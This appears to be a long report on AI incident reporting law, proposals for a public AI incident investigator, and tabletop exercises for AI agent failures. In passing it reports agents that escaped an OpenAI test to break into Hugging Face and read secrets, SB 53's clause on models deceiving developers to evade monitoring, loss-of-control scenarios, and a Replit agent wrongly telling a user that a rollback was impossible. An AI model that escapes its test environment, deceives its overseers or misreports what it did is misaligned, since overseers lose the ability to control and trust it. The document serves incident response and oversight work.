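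The Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time in August, demanding safety and security information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

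A Commission spokesperson said the questions focused on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A regulator checking compliance would naturally ask these questions, but the answers might not explain what caused the incidents.

### California and New York

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), as of July 2025 only the EU and China required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California enacted its own requirement that September in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not companies that only deploy those models.

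SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
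- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no harm, so it can include near misses. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to establish the cause.

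New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers of the largest models. An earlier version defined incidents in terms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the legislature replaced this with California's definition in 2026. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This law too requires a report but not an investigation of the cause.

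These definitions leave out most of the incidents that investigators have learned from. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so only the clause on deception could have applied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses that incident to argue for stronger duties to share information.

### A purchasing agent causes a power cut

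Suppose an electricity company in the EU builds a purchasing agent on a model it rents from another firm. The agent cancels what looks like a duplicate software licence. The software helped run the network, so 40,000 homes lose power for nine hours. Nobody is hurt, and engineers restore everything.

Article 73 would probably not apply, even after December 2027. The agent's purpose is to buy things, and under the Omnibus, software used only for efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The power cut suggests that this agent's failure would do so, but few companies would have classified the agent as a safety component beforehand. The disruption was also reversible. The result might be different if the agent had destroyed billing records that nobody could reconstruct, because the Commission's draft guidance treats the permanent loss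 of essential records as irreversible.

A third obstacle is that electricity companies already report major disruptions under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. Article 73 requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Its duty to investigate follows from the report, so it would seem not to apply to other incidents either. Article 73 also literally requires that the agent was placed on the market, and the company could argue that it never did this because it built the agent for itself.

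NIS2 requires the electricity company to look for a cause. The company must send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. Its final report, due within a month of the notification, must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. "Our purchasing software cancelled the licence" might meet this requirement, although it doesn't explain why the agent mistook the licence for a duplicate.

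To explain the cancellation, the company may need the model provider's logs. If the power fails on 1 March and the company sends its notification on 4 March, the final report is due by 4 April. A provider that deletes logs after 30 days will have deleted the record of the cancellation by 31 March, before the report is due.

The outage isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, so the model's developer has no duty to analyse it. But if someone who depends on a ventilator at home dies during the power cut, the developer must report the death if the model has systemic risk. If the developer has also signed the Code, it must report within 10 days and include a root cause analysis. However, the developer may never learn that its model was involved, because the AI Act requires deployers to tell providers about serious incidents only for high-risk systems.

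| What happens | Company running the agent | Model's developer | Who must look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shuts down a hotel chain's booking system for two days | No duty under these laws | No duty | Nobody |
| The agent causes the power cut in the EU | Three reports under NIS2 | No duty | The electricity company, as far as a probable root cause |
| Someone also dies | Three reports under NIS2 | Report to the AI Office, if the model has systemic risk | The electricity company, and the developer if it has signed the Code |
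| The same power cut and death happen in California or New York | No duty under SB 53 or RAISE | Report if this counts as loss of control | Nobody under SB 53 or RAISE |

In the last case, a mistaken cancellation probably does not amount to loss of control, since the agent may have stayed within its permissions. US electricity companies must also report some outages under rules for their own industry.

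If the electricity company had bought the agent as a software product, the manufacturer might also have to report the incident. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents that affect the security of products sold in the EU. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a further month. If the agent only made a bad purchase, the manufacturer may not have to report it, because nobody compromised the product's security.

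The hotel chain is in the weakest position. Nobody has to explain the failure, and the chain cannot make the model's developer help unless their contract requires it. The AI Act's rule on written agreements would be a good basis for such a contract, even where the Act doesn't require one, if the contract also covers access to the same model version for replays and the preservation of logs.

### Proposals for a public investigator

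Contracts cannot help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The usual model for the federal body that Arnold and Llerena want is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft and some other transport accidents.

The NTSB can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas. It determines an accident's probable cause and makes safety recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. By law, its reports can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical staff, who work under its direction, but it doesn't allow their lawyers to serve in that role.

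An AI investigator with the same powers could set the limits of its inquiry and demand data, unlike the outside researchers at OpenAI, who asked for data within limits the company set. It could order a company to preserve a model and allow supervised replays, and examine the training that METR's agreement excluded. It could also collect evidence from every deployer of a model, which might show that a failure that looks like bad luck at one company is common.

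The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some comparable powers. It can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, and order companies to keep data and give it access to their AI systems. These powers mainly cover systems whose maker also developed the model, so they would not cover the electricity company's agent. The AI Office also uses them to decide whether a company broke the law, so employees have less reason to be frank than in a no-blame investigation.

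The main practical objection is that an investigator can examine only the incidents it knows about. A crashed aircraft is hard to hide, but Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old test runs. Without broader reporting duties, an AI investigator would mostly examine what companies chose to disclose. It would also have to compete with AI companies to hire staff who could evaluate millions of transcripts. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times.

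Confidentiality is another problem, because the investigator would hold details of security flaws and training methods that attackers and competitors would want. It could publish its conclusions without those details, but outsiders would then have to trust its judgement, much as they already have to trust METR's on Anthropic's research. A protected investigation could also conflict with lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI. A reasonable compromise might be to follow the NTSB's rules, which keep the board's conclusions out of damages cases but let the parties use the underlying facts.

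The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board on the NTSB's model. In 2024 the board published a severely critical report on how hackers had entered Microsoft's email service. But it had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. To avoid the same weaknesses, an AI investigator would need a statute that establishes it and defines its powers.

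Congress has not created a body with the power to demand records after an AI incident. California's legislature passed SB 813 in 2026, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The bill concerns independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems against safety standards. Such checks might prevent some incidents, but they would not replace an investigative body. It would be sensible to start with duties to report incidents and preserve evidence, since any investigator would depend on them. It would also be sensible to have a small federal team investigate only a few of the most serious cases each year.

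## Tabletop exercises on AI incidents and how they are designed

A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a simulated incident, is a cheap way to look for gaps in a company's plans for handling AI agent failures. Some EU rules allow a company only 24 hours to send its first warning about an incident, and in the same hours somebody has to stop the agent, save the records and reach the model's provider. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. Companies can learn from them how to rehearse cooperation between organisations, but they would have to add a good deal to rehearse investigating an agent.

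### CISA's two exercises

CISA held the first exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and from government bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, led the exercise.

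The participants worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response. The scenario seems to have involved an attacker, because one participating company described simulating the compromise of a critical AI system and another described simulating adversarial threats.

If 50 people take equal turns over four hours, each gets less than five minutes. That may be enough time to discover that two organisations each expect the other to warn customers, but not to examine how any one organisation would investigate.

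CISA held the second exercise later in 2024, with Scale AI as host. This time the participants included critical infrastructure organisations that were building AI into their operations, and they tested a draft of CISA's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a web page that also offers the scenarios for reuse, gives four main objectives for the two exercises:

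- explore opportunities to share information about cyber incidents in systems that use AI
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- find weaknesses in the response plans, information sharing and resilience of industry and government
- assess what government, industry and international participants need in order to share information and work together

Three of the four objectives mention information sharing, and none mentions establishing why an AI system acted as it did. That was reasonable for CISA, which wanted a guide to collaboration, but a company that copied these objectives would practise notifying people about an incident and not how to explain it.

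The order of the two exercises is worth copying. CISA used the first to gather material for the playbook and the second to test a draft, so participants in the second had specific text to try out.

CISA released the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with that information, so the exercises' main theme clearly carried over into the playbook. The exercises' other contributions are harder to identify. CISA says they helped refine the playbook, and Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credits the process with making it practical, but neither gives an example of a passage that participants tried to follow and could not.

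A Cisco employee who attended the first exercise published some lessons from it: collaborate, share information quickly, build trust between companies and government, protect the supply chain of open-source models, and hold exercises regularly. This is sensible advice, but the employee could have written most of it before the exercise. It would have been more useful to describe a decision that the participants got wrong or could not make.

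### Designing an exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American method for designing exercises in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The document's examples involve chemical spills, but FEMA encourages planners to adapt the method. Most of it would work for an exercise in which a small online shop's agent deletes real customer accounts instead of test accounts.

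Designers start with a part of the plan that might fail. FEMA has planners review existing procedures, known risks and after-action reports from past exercises and incidents. The shop's plan might say that the operations manager revokes the agent's database password in an emergency. A short exercise can test just this clause, which fails if the manager is on holiday and nobody else has the necessary rights.

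The planners then turn the clause into objectives that an observer can check. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and gives the example of city staff sending out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a spill. CISA's objectives to "explore" and "examine" would not pass this test, because almost any discussion would satisfy them. The shop could set two:

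- Within 15 minutes of the first complaint, somebody revokes the agent's database password.
- Within an hour, somebody sends the model's provider a request to preserve its logs, naming the account and the time window.

An evaluator can use a clock and a copy of the request to judge both. FEMA wants planners to start on the evaluation criteria early enough for the criteria to shape the scenario. If they write the scenario first, they can easily end up with an exciting one in which nobody needs the clause they meant to test.

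The scenario should be plausible and challenging, with enough technical detail for players to work with. Planners also have to decide whether to include an attacker. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021. Of these, 95 percent involved no attacker.

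Those incidents predate today's agents, and the share depends heavily on how the cases were collected. In the Agent Incident Registry, failures without an attacker make up 19 percent of all records but 47 percent of those with real harm. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of a company's own risk, but they suggest that a company that rehearses only attacks will be unprepared for many of the failures that hurt people.

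The ground truth is the set of facts behind the scenario that the designers know and the players have to find out. FEMA describes it as a document that keeps the scenario's details consistent and that a designated adviser oversees during play. FEMA lists it only for exercises in which people carry out their actual duties, and has planners give it to all participants. An investigation exercise needs one even when it is a tabletop, but players must not see the causes, because their task is to find them. The shop's ground truth would state what caused the deletion, which record proves each cause, and which questions cannot be answered from the surviving records.

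Players learn about the incident through injects, pieces of new information that arrive at planned moments. FEMA keeps these in a master list with the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and related objective for each. Suppose the shop's agent starts deleting 50 accounts a minute at 10:00. Part of the list might look like this:

| Scenario time | From | To | Message | Expected response |
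|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | A customer | Support clerk | "My account has disappeared" | The clerk alerts whoever is in charge |
| 10:30 | Database monitor | Programmer | 1,500 accounts have gone and the number is rising | Somebody revokes the agent's password |
| 10:50, only if the agent still has access | Hosting company | Shop's owner | 2,500 accounts have gone | The owner has the password revoked |

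The last row is what FEMA calls a contingency inject, a prompt that the organisers give only if the players miss an expected step. It keeps the exercise moving but can hide the failure that the exercise was meant to reveal, so evaluators should record that the players needed the prompt. If the players act earlier than expected, FEMA advises evaluators to note the time and not to interrupt.

A facilitator leads the discussion, while evaluators and note-takers observe. Planners don't usually play because they know the answers, although FEMA allows it when staff are scarce. This is awkward for a small company, where the only engineer who can write a realistic record of the agent's actions may also be the one who would have to read it in a real incident. The company could ask the scaffold's supplier to write the record instead, so that the engineer can play.

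*AgentBnB* (2025), a paper about a browser-based cybersecurity exercise that uses a language model, lists five common weaknesses of conventional tabletops:

- They take a lot of planning, so organisations find it hard to repeat them.
- Their fixed scripts are predictable.
- One participant often has to play several people, such as the lawyer and the technical lead.
- The organisers rarely make lasting use of the lessons.
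- Many scenarios leave out how legal, executive and technical teams depend on one another.

The third weakness matters less at the shop, where the owner may in practice be both the executive and the person who calls the lawyer. In a larger company, it is a good reason to postpone the exercise until the lawyer can attend. In-Q-Tel's AI role-play lasts only 60 minutes, so it is easier to schedule and repeat.

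FEMA wants the facilitator to remind players that the exercise is a no-fault environment. This has the same purpose as the no-blame rule in aviation. An employee who fears looking incompetent will say "I would revoke the password" rather than admit they don't know where to do it.

The players discuss what went well and badly as soon as the exercise ends. The facilitators and evaluators then hold their own debrief. FEMA has evaluators first reconstruct what happened by comparing the players' decisions with what the plan required, and then look for "the most basic causal factor" behind each problem. Accident investigators have good reasons to doubt that there is only one, so it is better to list every contributing cause the evaluators can support. For the shop, the causes might be that only the manager was allowed to revoke the password and that the plan named no deputy.

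The after-action report lists corrections, each with an owner and a deadline, and somebody has to track them until they are complete. FEMA's own example of a good correction is weak. A city plans a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what in a chemical spill. It sets one deadline for finishing the plans and another, two weeks later, for identifying the people to invite. Neither deadline is for holding the seminar, and the city could hold it without making anybody less confused. The shop could instead set a deadline of 1 March for giving a second employee the right to revoke the password, and require that employee to revoke it in a drill that week.

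### What a scenario about an agent has to add

In an ordinary tabletop exercise, the facilitator describes a moment and the scenario pauses while the players discuss it, but an agent would keep acting. At the shop, it would affect another 500 customers during a ten-minute discussion of who has the authority to act, and the players should see that number rise as they talk.

The designers therefore need rules for what the agent does next. FEMA classifies exercises in which players' choices change the course of events as a separate type, called games, and a good agent exercise borrows from them. The rules should match the agent's real permissions. If the players revoke the database password, the deletions stop, but the agent can still send emails until somebody revokes that access too. If they kill the process without saving the session, the facilitator removes from the evidence the pages that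 existed only in the session.

Designers can also compress a real timeline. On 19 July 2026, the agents started reading secrets 160 minutes after the alert, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs 334 minutes after it. If the exercise compresses those 334 minutes into an hour, the agents reach the secrets after about 29 minutes, so players who spend half an hour deciding whether the alert is serious will be too late to prevent that.

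The players also need transcripts to read, because a facilitator who summarises the agent's run has already done much of the investigation for them. At 250 words a minute, one person needs about 48 minutes to read a 12,000-word transcript. Three people can divide it and finish in 16 minutes, but then nobody reads all of it, and they may miss a connection between an early instruction and a later action. This problem is worth including in the exercise because it can easily happen in a real investigation.

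The scenario's decisive mistake should come some way before the first visible error, as it often does in real runs. Players should be able to request the model's exact input at one important step, so they can check whether it still contained a particular instruction. The easiest way to make the scenario convincing is probably to run the company's own agent on a copy of the system with invented data until it fails.

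At some point in the exercise, an employee should ask the agent what happened and pass on a fluent, plausible answer that is wrong. In the Replit incident, Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Evaluators can check whether the players report the agent's answer as fact in their findings. For the test to be fair, the players must be able to obtain a record that contradicts the answer. The agent should also be right in some exercises, or regular participants will learn to reject its explanations without checking them.

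Some of the logs should be missing, preferably because of the company's real retention settings. Players should have to request a log and wait before learning that nobody has it, because they will plan differently if the facilitator announces this at the start. Some questions will then be impossible to answer, and evaluators should give full credit for that finding. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests asking whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its artifacts, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Players under pressure to finish may well write that there was no tampering when they can say only that they found no evidence of it.

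The scenario must also include the model's provider. FEMA uses a simulation cell, a group of organisers who answer on behalf of organisations not taking part. Whoever plays the provider should follow the actual contract, including how long the provider keeps logs, who answers at night and what it will disclose. If the contract doesn't oblige the provider to help, the person playing it should delay or refuse. Sending perfect logs within ten minutes would teach the players to rely on help they may never get.

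SANS raises two related problems. A provider might refuse to process a company's artifacts in the middle of an incident, as happened to Hugging Face. Or a supplier's internal test might break into the company's systems, and the company would need to know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers. SANS also asks whether a company has run a tabletop with two or more incidents at once. Simultaneous incidents are quite plausible with agents, because a change to one hosted model could affect several agents at the same time.

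Giving important facts to only one player helps show whether information reaches the people who need it. At OpenAI, what the on-call staff knew about the agents' message board never reached the leaders who handled the next incident. An exercise can test for this failure by giving a junior engineer a similar fact and seeing whether it reaches the person who decides on a restart.

A discussion can't test how long an investigation step takes. When a player says "we would check what that account has been doing", nobody at the table knows whether the check would take five minutes or two days. SANS recommends picking a service account (a login for software instead of a person) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. The company can run this drill on the real system before the tabletop and use the measured time in the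 scenario.

### Exercises on loss of control

Other exercises have dealt with an AI system that its developer can no longer control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, ran one on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington, and describes it in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants first discussed the institute's research on AI risks, then took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

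The participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then faced the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. They had to decide which reports they could verify, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate.

The institute concluded that existing crisis responses may not cope with AI threats, which can develop quickly and be hard to interpret. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies. The conclusion may be correct, but the organisers designed the scenario to be fast and ambiguous, so the participants' difficulties are weak evidence for it. The scenario also had so many complications that it is hard to tell which gap in the plans caused the most trouble.

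The ambiguous intelligence is the part investigators could best reuse. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in June 2026, when an accurate alert about an attack looked like a normal part of a hacking test. A narrower exercise could leave out the foreign interference and have participants work out only what evidence would show whether an agent had left its test environment, who has that evidence, and what to do while waiting for it.

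Existing plans give exercise designers little to test. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. Its framework distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The first kind requires response plans, while the second calls for investment in prevention. Response exercises should therefore use the first kind, since players learn little from a scenario that their decisions cannot affect.

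AI developers also hold exercises, but they have published very little about them. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

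The public knows only that OpenAI has run exercises, not whether they include an investigation, who takes part, or whether they have changed any procedure. OpenAI could answer the last question without revealing a security flaw, for example by stating whether staff in an exercise knew who could stop a test run and how long they took to stop it.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to how people use such scenarios. He argues that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe and the press treats the fact that serious people are imagining it as evidence of the threat. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but rehearsing for one does not make that forecast more likely to be right. An exercise can show that a plan would fail under certain conditions, but not how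 likely those conditions are. The objection is weaker for scenarios based on incidents that have already happened, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 give a company enough of those to start with.

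## How well exercises prepare people, and how that is measured

No published study seems to have tested whether rehearsing an AI agent incident helps people handle a real one. The closest evidence comes from hospitals and public health agencies, which have studied their emergency exercises for about twenty years, and from surveys of companies that suffered data breaches.

The health studies measure participants' confidence, their knowledge, their performance in a later exercise, or their performance in a real emergency. Most cover only confidence and knowledge, which are the easiest to measure. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, found many reports of immediate benefits but very little evidence of lasting effects on preparedness or response. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation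 of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still described the effect on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. They looked for studies on how to improve exercises and found 15, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

### Confidence and knowledge

People nearly always feel more capable after training. In one study covered by *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, 120 participants rated their own skills at an average of 2.2 out of 5 beforehand and 4.0 afterwards. The average was 4.3 at a later follow-up, but only 59 answered. People who got little out of the training may have been less likely to reply, so the last increase doesn't show that anyone improved.

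Knowledge scores usually rise too. In one emergency preparedness course included in the same review, the average score of 817 people on a 15-question test rose from 72 to 94. Nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals also knew more after the tabletop programme described in *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* reports that 78 emergency staff, hospital administrators and community workers in South India improved on every part of a questionnaire after lectures and tabletop exercises with miniature figures. But that study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the lectures or from seeing the questionnaire a second time.

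*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* avoided the second problem by asking different questions on the same topics after the exercise, but this created another, since the second set may have been easier. Giving each set to half the participants before the exercise and to the other half afterwards would solve both.

*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* summarises a stronger study, a randomised trial in India by Rohini and colleagues. The trial compared 30 nurse educators who received disaster training with a control group of 30. The trained group did better on knowledge and skills, and on behaviour three months later. If the reported statistics compare the two groups directly, the differences were large, at about 1.2 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.8 for skills. However, the programme combined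 online theory with practical simulation, so the trial can't show how much the simulation contributed.

*Training Nurses for Disasters* reviews a study in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or a conventional workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills.

### Performance in exercises and in a real attack

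To measure how training changes performance, someone has to watch people work before and after it. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes a rural hospital where independent evaluators from the national health department assessed a full exercise in October 2023. The hospital then designed its training around the weaknesses they found. A second exercise can show whether staff have improved, provided it is as hard as the first, though some of the improvement may come from staff learning how exercises work. Studies with a baseline and outside scoring are much rarer than questionnaire studies.

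The best evidence from a real emergency concerns the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, health services in the city had held two exercises on a mass-casualty attack. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion, and in Exercise Socrates staff carried out their roles in real time. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

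| Average rating by responders | Exercised (36) | Not exercised (50) |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| External communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Only one of the 18 measures, the first in the table, differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain. People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained than those who hadn't, but they didn't rate their own or their organisation's performance significantly higher. With groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a true difference of less than half a point.

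Comparing people who attended the exercises with people who didn't may also be the wrong test, because an exercise could plausibly improve a response without creating any difference between the two groups. Some responders who had missed the exercises said they benefited from working beside colleagues who had attended. Hospitals had also fixed problems with blood supply that the exercises exposed, which would have helped everybody. One interviewee said that health services would not have used their new plan for distributing casualties that night if the Socrates exercise had not shown that it worked.

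But Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence", because they relied entirely on responders' own accounts and didn't compare treatment times or patients' outcomes. Some of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises.

The survey's most useful result for a company may be the difference between the two exercises. Among Socrates participants, 24 of 28 (86 percent) said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 (38 percent) for Elsa, the tabletop exercise. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the samples are small and Elsa mainly involved commanders, while Socrates also involved people who treat patients.

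### Breach costs and better-run companies

Security firms often argue that companies lose less in a data breach if they test their response plans. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2023) compared how long organisations took to deal with breaches, depending on whether they had a response team and tested their plan.

| Preparation | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
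| Neither | 216 | 90 | 306 |
| Response team only | 208 | 80 | 288 |
| Plan testing only | 196 | 62 | 258 |
| Both | 194 | 58 | 252 |

IBM also associates high levels of response planning and testing with savings of $1.49 million per breach. ASIS International's *How Proactive Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Costs* (2023) cites savings of $232,000 from the same study. The larger figure compares companies that do a lot of planning and testing with those that do little or none, while the smaller one compares them with the average.

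Neither figure shows that testing caused the saving. Suppose that 50 well-run companies each lose $3 million in a breach and 50 badly run companies each lose $5 million. Suppose also that testing has no effect, but 40 of the well-run companies test and only 10 of the badly run ones do. The companies that test will lose $3.4 million on average and the rest $4.6 million, so testing will appear to save $1.2 million.

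IBM's own table suggests something like this. A rehearsed plan should mainly help after a company knows about a breach, but companies that only tested their plans also identified breaches 20 days sooner than companies that did neither. The more likely explanation seems to be that companies that test their plans also tend to have better monitoring, although an exercise might expose a gap in the alerts.

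IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It lists 21 practices associated with lower costs and estimates the effect of each in isolation. The savings add up to about $3.8 million, or roughly 85 percent of the $4.44 million average cost of a breach. A company that adopted all 21 would be unlikely to save that much. The savings overlap, presumably because the same companies adopt many of the practices. The 2025 list doesn't include response planning and testing.

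A bias in the other direction can make testing look less useful than it is, because an expensive breach may prompt a company to start testing, and the company may then appear in the data as one that tests. In IBM's 2023 study, 51 percent of breached organisations planned to spend more on security, and half of those planned to spend it on response planning and testing.

The insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers about their security with later insurance claims. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly held tabletop exercises and drills were 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event. If 100 in 1,000 companies without exercises had such an event, 87 in 1,000 companies with them would. Marsh suggests that planning encourages good security generally, but companies with good security may be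 more likely to plan. Marsh also advises clients on cyber risk, so it has an interest in the result.

An insurer could test whether exercises reduce claims by offering them free to a random selection of its clients and comparing those clients' claims with the others' a year later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8.7 percent in the share of clients that make a claim, it would need nearly 8,000 companies in each group. Smaller trials could still measure more immediate outcomes, such as how long staff take to revoke an agent's access.

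The 2026 edition of IBM's study has the same weakness. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches that organisations contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for slower ones. SecureWorld attributes almost all of the difference to speed, but large and complicated breaches cost more and take longer to contain.

### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

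Press reports in 2026 often repeated that only one in five organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures. The figure comes from the *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) by Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm that surveyed 950 senior US business leaders between 23 February and 18 March. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that another 48 percent had a written plan they had not tested, 29 percent were developing one, and 3 percent had none.

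Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits when companies believe they are unprepared. The figure may still be right, but the survey was a rough way to measure readiness. The firm recruited 100 people from each of most of the ten industries it surveyed, including private equity, regardless of the industry's size. A third of the respondents worked in finance and may not have known what their security team had rehearsed. Some respondents may have counted an hour's conversation as a test, and a plan for "AI failures" might cover a biased hiring tool but not an agent that deletes data.

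The breakdown by industry is even less certain. Grant Thornton reports that only 7 percent of manufacturers had a tested plan, the lowest share of any industry. That is seven of 100 respondents, so even with a random sample the true share could be from about 3 to 14 percent. The survey is decent evidence that testing is uncommon. The share of companies that have rehearsed investigating an agent is probably much lower than 20 percent, because a response plan can cover containment without covering investigation.

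### Scoring an exercise

Most companies will not have enough real incidents to learn whether their exercises help, so they have to evaluate the exercises directly. There is no standard tool for this. Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt developed an evaluation questionnaire because reliable and validated tools were lacking. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* found no research showing which assessment method is best, although several studies had found video useful. A second evaluator can use a recording to score the same events without having attended the exercise.

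The simplest tool is an observer's checklist with at least one item for each objective, worded so that two people watching the same exercise would mark each item the same way.

A company can find out how reliable its checklist is by having two people complete it separately. Suppose that they agree on 16 of 20 items, or 80 percent, and that each marks 16 items as done. Two people who ticked 16 items at random would agree on 68 percent on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

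κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 80 percent agreement is much less impressive here than it sounds. The four disputed items are worth discussing because their wording is probably vague.

Timed tasks need less judgement to assess. SANS asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. During the Hugging Face intrusion, alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity and did not page anyone on call. A company could test its paging by triggering a harmless alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and recording when somebody responds. SANS also suggests measuring how long it takes to replace every password and key, and asks when the company last did this for real.

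Staff forget what they practised, so scoring them only on the day of the exercise is not enough. One Manchester responder who had relied on recent practice wondered whether it would have helped as much six months later. One study in the review by Chambers and colleagues used independent evaluators and surveyed participants again one and six months after a virtual tabletop exercise. Six months after its own exercise, a company could ask the same people to find the agent's logs without help.

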